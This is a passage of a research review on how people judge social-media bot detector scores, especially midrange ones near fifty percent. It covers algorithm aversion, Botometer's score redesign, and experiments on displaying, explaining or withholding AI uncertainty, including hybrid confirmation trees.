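In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the algorithm was more accurate than people. Yet participants who had seen it perform, including those who had watched it do better than a person, had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than participants who had not. The researchers' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

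None of these studies used midrange scores. A forecast that a student will finish at the 50th percentile is a definite prediction, and the student's actual rank can prove it wrong. But no single account can prove a detector's score of fifty percent wrong, because either answer is compatible with it. Any aversion to such a score would have to come from mistakes the user had seen the detector make on other accounts, or from a feeling that an undecided answer is itself a failure.

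Users seldom find out whether a stranger's account is automated, but they know whether their own is. In the Botometer feedback that Elmas analysed, most people who answered "human" were vouching for themselves or someone they knew. A person whose own account gets a high score knows the detector is wrong, and may then dismiss all its later scores, including midrange ones. This would be what Dietvorst and colleagues call algorithm aversion, though nobody measured it in those users.

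Their participants also had to accept or reject the model for all ten forecasts at once. A three-study follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Someone who reads a bot score can combine it with other evidence and always chooses the label themselves, so the all-or-nothing choice may overstate how strongly people would resist a bot score.

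### Preferring the machine

Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency when people hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound too low. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half read that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because an algorithm had averaged the earlier participants' guesses.

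Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a person. People also gave more weight to algorithms when predicting the popularity of songs and how attractive one person would find another. When Logg and colleagues asked 199 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

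The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who hadn't seen the model's performance chose it more often than they chose themselves or another person. A newcomer to bot detection may therefore trust the tool at first but stop trusting it after seeing it make a few mistakes. Fu and Hanaki's students, who also got no feedback, gave GPT-4 more weight than they gave other students.

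The preference for algorithms was weaker in two situations that are common in bot detection. In the first, participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, much like a user who already suspects an account. In the second, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. An analyst who investigates bots professionally might resist a detector's score more than an occasional user who sees the same one.

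These experiments didn't use midrange scores either. The advice was a definite number, such as 163 pounds, and in the first experiment it was almost perfect. Greater trust in algorithms could even make users less likely to follow a midrange score. A user who thinks highly of the detector may conclude that if it can't classify the account, nobody can, and leave the account unlabelled.

### Reluctance to accuse

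Doubts about a detector should matter whichever label the evidence supports, but reluctance to accuse should affect only the label "bot". Several of the surveys suggest why people might hesitate to use that label. In the Pew Research Center survey, 80 percent of those who had heard of bots believed that people mostly used them for bad purposes. Calling an account a bot therefore implies that software posts its messages and suggests that somebody is using it for bad purposes.

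The penalties people want for bots also make detection mistakes more harmful. Kats and Sharif asked their 297 participants what social networks should do with the bots they detect. About 62 percent wanted networks to suspend malicious bots and mark benign ones, and another 21 percent wanted them to suspend all bots. Only 12 percent preferred to allow all bots and mark them. So more than four in five favoured a policy that would suspend a real person if the detector was wrong. The survey offered no option for accounts whose status was uncertain, such as requesting verification.

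People's labels also fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Participants in the same study missed 40 percent of the bots but mistook only 23 percent of the other accounts for bots, so they leaned towards "human", as people did in several other experiments. When Kats and Sharif repeated the study with 139 employees of a software company, this tendency almost disappeared. The employees missed 34 percent of the bots and mistook 31 percent of the other accounts for bots.

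The employees needed less evidence than the other group to answer "bot", with a signal detection response criterion of 0.04 compared with 0.24. The two groups were about equally good at the task, with sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.98. The employees were also older and lived mostly in North America, so their profession may not be the reason for the difference. Neither group explained what harm it thought a false accusation would do.

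A midrange score should lead cautious people to drop some "bot" answers but not to add any. Suppose a judge considers a false accusation three times as bad as a missed bot and therefore answers "bot" only when more than 75 percent sure. The table shows what happens if the judge moves towards a score of fifty percent by the average weights that Logg and colleagues found for advice from people and from algorithms.

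| First estimate | Label before the score | Estimate with weight 0.30 | Label | Estimate with weight 0.45 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | human | 36% | human | 39% | human |
| 60% | human | 57% | human | 55.5% | human |
| 80% | bot | 71% | human | 66.5% | human |
| 90% | bot | 78% | bot | 72% | human |

The score can lead people to withdraw an accusation but not to make a new one, because moving towards fifty percent can't take anyone above 75. With a weight of 0.30, everyone who starts between 75 and about 86 percent changes their label to "human", and with a weight of 0.45 the range extends to about 95 percent. People who trust the detector more will therefore call fewer accounts bots, and an observer who counts only "bot" labels could wrongly conclude that they distrust it.

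These weights are averages over people who may have behaved very differently, and they come from guesses about a person's body weight, so the exact ranges are only illustrative. The direction of the pattern depends only on the threshold. A judge who considers missed bots worse than false accusations, and answers "bot" above 25 percent, would show the reverse pattern, because a score of fifty percent could only lead to more accusations.

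An experiment could separate distrust of the detector from reluctance to accuse. Participants would estimate the probability that an account is a bot and decide whether to act against it, both before and after seeing a midrange score. Half would decide whether to mute the account for themselves, and the other half whether to report it for suspension. If people distrust the detector, their estimates should barely change in either group. If they are reluctant to accuse, their estimates should change by about the same amount in both groups, but people who are equally sure that an account is a bot should be less willing to report it than to mute it.

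## Tests of different ways to show an uncertain score

The designers of a bot detector can show a midrange score as a number, replace it with a word such as "uncertain", explain what produced it, or withhold it and leave the decision to the user. They can also ask users for their own answer first, then combine it with the detector's. Botometer's developers kept the number but changed its scale and added a second number beside it.

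### Botometer's redesign

The third version of Botometer, released in May 2018, changed how it presented scores because users kept misreading them. The changes Yang and colleagues describe include recalibrating the scores, which spread them out from the crowded middle of the scale, and then multiplying them by 5, so that 0.5 became 2.5 and looked less like a probability.

The third change, the Complete Automation Probability, gives users an actual probability that the account is a bot. For a score S, it is

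P(bot | S) = P(bot) × P(S | bot) / [P(bot) × P(S | bot) + P(human) × P(S | human)]

P(bot) is the base rate, which the developers set at 0.15. P(S | bot) and P(S | human) are how common the score is among bots and among humans. The developers estimated both by fitting polynomials of degree 40 to the scores in their training data, because sorting the scores into bins produced sudden jumps and a standard smoothing method gave biased results near 0 and 1. They used raw scores because calibration stretches the scale in the same way for bots and humans, which leaves the ratio of P(S | bot) to P(S | human) unchanged.

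For an account at 2.5 out of 5, this probability equals the 15 percent base rate if the calibration data were half bots and half humans. But the datasets that the developers list contain 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans, or about 65 percent bots. If they calibrated on all of these accounts, the probability is about 9 percent.

There is little evidence that users understood the new scores better. The developers' survey, which began three months after the release, asked people who had used both versions to compare them. The paper concludes that users "seem to appreciate these changes", but people can like a display and still misread it. They may also have been responding to the new version's other features or its additional training data. Eighty percent of users found the scores easy to understand, but there is no earlier group to compare them with.

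Some researchers continued to confuse the two numbers. *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* (2022) calls the overall bot score the Complete Automation Probability, and *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) uses that name for the subscores too. *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis* (2019), a study of 1.13 million accounts, lowered its threshold to 0.3, partly because the recalibrated scores no longer centred on 0.5. If a scale is calibrated to an even mix of bots and humans but 15 percent of accounts are bots, an account scoring 0.3 has a 7 percent chance of being a bot. A few papers can't show how common such mistakes are, but these researchers probably knew the tool better than most visitors to the website did.

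### A number or a category

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to classify statements as true or false, sometimes with help from the language model GPT-4o. Participants were about equally accurate whether they saw the model's exact probability or one of three coarser signals, equivalent to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true". They were significantly less accurate without the model. This suggests that a designer could merge scores of 45, 50 and 55 percent into one category with very little loss of accuracy.

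However, the experiment showed the coarser signals as probabilities too, to keep differences in wording from affecting the results. It therefore didn't test whether people respond to the word "uncertain" the same way they respond to "50%".

The same experiment also tested having the AI decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the rest. Overall accuracy was about the same whether or not people saw the AI's probability for their cases. That fits the finding that people act more on confident advice, but even a perfectly rational reader would gain little from an uncertain probability.

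*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested ChatGPT's fact-checks of political headlines, which often used the category "unsure". These fact-checks didn't significantly help people tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did. This result combines "unsure" with definite verdicts, so it doesn't show the effect of "unsure" on its own.

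### Adding an explanation

An explanation could help people decide what to do with an uncertain result, for example by pointing out conflicting evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants saw an AI's verdict on each claim, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open. One group also read why the AI was more or less certain, another read the reasons for its verdict, and a third read only the verdict and percentage restated.

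For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so they could leave doubtful cases undecided. The table shows how often they used the verdict.

| Explanation | AI certainty above 50% | AI certainty below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 58% | 46% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 66% | 50% |
| None | 64% | 44% |

Participants used the verdict less often when the AI was less certain, but the type of explanation made no significant difference. The explanation type didn't affect their confidence in their own decisions either, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports on the same experiment. On a scale from 1 to 7, confidence averaged about 5.9 when the AI was more certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was less certain.

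The documents may have made the explanations unnecessary. Participants who got no explanation were more likely to open all the documents. Participants could also easily have misread the certainty percentage as the chance that the verdict was right, when the researchers had calculated it from the entropy of the model's output. For example, one claim came with the verdict "False" and a certainty of 31 percent. If that were the chance that the claim was false, the AI should have answered "True".

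Explanations had a larger effect in one of the three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Calibrated reliance here means following an AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The participants were university students in science and technology who earned money for each correct answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students did visual puzzles in which they picked the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent, but their confidence hardly changed. After the explanation, accuracy was 49 percent, but confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5.

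In the other two experiments, each group of 20 students saw a different display. One experiment gave 100 participants ten visual puzzles, and the other gave 80 participants ten logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten questions in both. The table includes the displays most relevant to uncertain scores and a rule that Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards.

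| Task | Display | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Visual puzzles | Answer and AI explanation | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Gap rule (calculated) | 69.5% | 95.0% | 31.2% |
| Logic questions | Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
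| Logic questions | Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic questions | Answer and AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the visual puzzles, students without AI got 24.6 percent right, and every group with AI did much better. The differences between the displays were not statistically significant, so probabilities may have come out ahead by chance. The groups also saw answers from different AI models. On the logic questions, the group shown AI explanations clearly did best and was the only one to score higher than the AI itself, which got 60 percent right.

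Neither set of probabilities was calibrated. For the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 stated its confidence in each option, and it often gave a wrong answer high confidence. The poor result for probabilities is therefore evidence against showing overconfident numbers, but weaker evidence about showing a calibrated 50%.

The gap rule accepts the AI's answer if the AI's probability for its top option is more than 10 percentage points above its probability for the second, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. Cohen and colleagues set the 10-point threshold before they looked at participants' performance, then applied the rule to existing answers from the 20 students who saw probabilities. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 percent, mainly because the rule would have restored correct AI answers that students had rejected. Nobody has tested the rule on new participants, and ten puzzles are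 too few to show that 10 points is a good threshold.

A bot detector has only two options, so a gap of more than 10 points between them means a score below 0.45 or above 0.55. The rule would leave people only the accounts that score from 0.45 to 0.55. But the calculation assumes that people who know they are getting the AI's difficult cases would answer exactly as they did before.

### Withholding the AI's answer

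*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people judge a case differently when they know that an AI has left it to a person, which researchers call "deferring". Bondi, Koster and colleagues showed 198 people photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether an animal was present. All 80 photographs had AI scores in a range where the AI was less reliable than people.

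Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. The table shows their accuracy. The figures for photographs with a prediction are calculated from the published averages.

| | No prediction | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No message about deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

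Participants did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message warned people that the photograph was difficult, so they concentrated harder, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

Seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs that the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. People and the AI tended to struggle with the same photographs, so people were often already unsure when they saw a wrong prediction. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, but the AI was right on 57.7 percent of all the photographs on which it deferred. With that mix, showing the prediction would have lowered accuracy by less than 1 point instead of about 2.

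The prediction was always definite ("animal" or "no animal"), so the experiment is evidence against displays that pair an uncertain score with a definite label, such as "50%: bot". It doesn't show that the number alone would do harm.

Telling people that a model defers to them can also change which mistakes they make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI gave separate scores for three possible causes. For one group, the researchers replaced scores likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers considered the AI's score harmful.

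| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the score prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. They may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The scores for the other causes may also have distracted them. If the first explanation is right, people who see "no result" for an account may take it as a sign that the account is human, and miss more bots.

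This experiment is only a rough guide to real deferral. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so about 89 percent of the hidden predictions were wrong. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue could have contributed to the later mistakes.

A designer can also withhold the verdict but show the evidence behind it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid checks that gave the most common rating. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62 percent or less, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, and the human raters' majority answer was right 71.3 percent.

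Leaving those 280 sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. Accuracy reached 91.3 percent when the raters also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. Displays that included the AI's labels and confidence led people to follow the AI too often. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as raters gained practice, so a display that helps occasional users may not help experienced ones.

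### Collecting people's answers first

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's advice, and that answer is final. Neither person sees a score, so it can't sway their judgement.

Berger and colleagues compared this tree with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 human judgements. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

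The tree does better because a second judge is about twice as likely to side with a correct AI as someone who has already disagreed with it. But second judges rejected wrong AI answers only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who received the answer as advice. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. It did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51 percent of the time.

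These results come from combining answers that people had already given. In practice, second judges might know that they only get disputed cases, and the wildlife experiment shows that knowing this can affect accuracy.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give formulas for the method's accuracy and cost. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, then

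accuracy = pm + p²(1 − m) + (1 − p)mp

human judgements per case = 2 − [pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)]

The table applies the formulas to people who are right 60 percent of the time, roughly the estimate for ambiguous profiles in the experiment by Yan and colleagues.

| Method | Accuracy | Human judgements per account |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 60% | 1 |
| Tree, AI right 50% of the time | 60% | 1.50 |
| Tree, AI right 60% of the time | 64.8% | 1.48 |
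| Tree, AI right 80% of the time | 74.4% | 1.44 |
| Majority of up to three people | 64.8% | 2.48 |

When the AI is right half the time, as it is when a score really means a fifty percent chance of a bot, the tree is exactly as accurate as one person but costs 50 percent more. The gains in the ten datasets therefore probably come mostly from cases where the AI had a clear answer. Asking more people would be better for midrange accounts, but ambiguous accounts may fool many of them in the same way, so a majority vote may help less than the table suggests.

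The AI alone may be more accurate than the tree, even where the tree works well. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the AI alone was more accurate in all six datasets, so the tree makes most sense when a person has to approve every decision.

The tree also requires a definite answer from the AI, so the threshold determines how a midrange score counts. With a threshold of 0.75, a score of 0.5 counts as "human", and the account gets the label "bot" only if both people choose it. With a threshold of 0.25, the same score counts as "bot", and only one person needs to choose "bot". Suppose each person recognises 55 percent of bots and mistakes 30 percent of humans for bots, and their errors are independent. With the high threshold, 30 percent of the midrange bots and 9 percent of the midrange humans are labelled "bot". With the low threshold, the figures are 80 percent and 51 percent.
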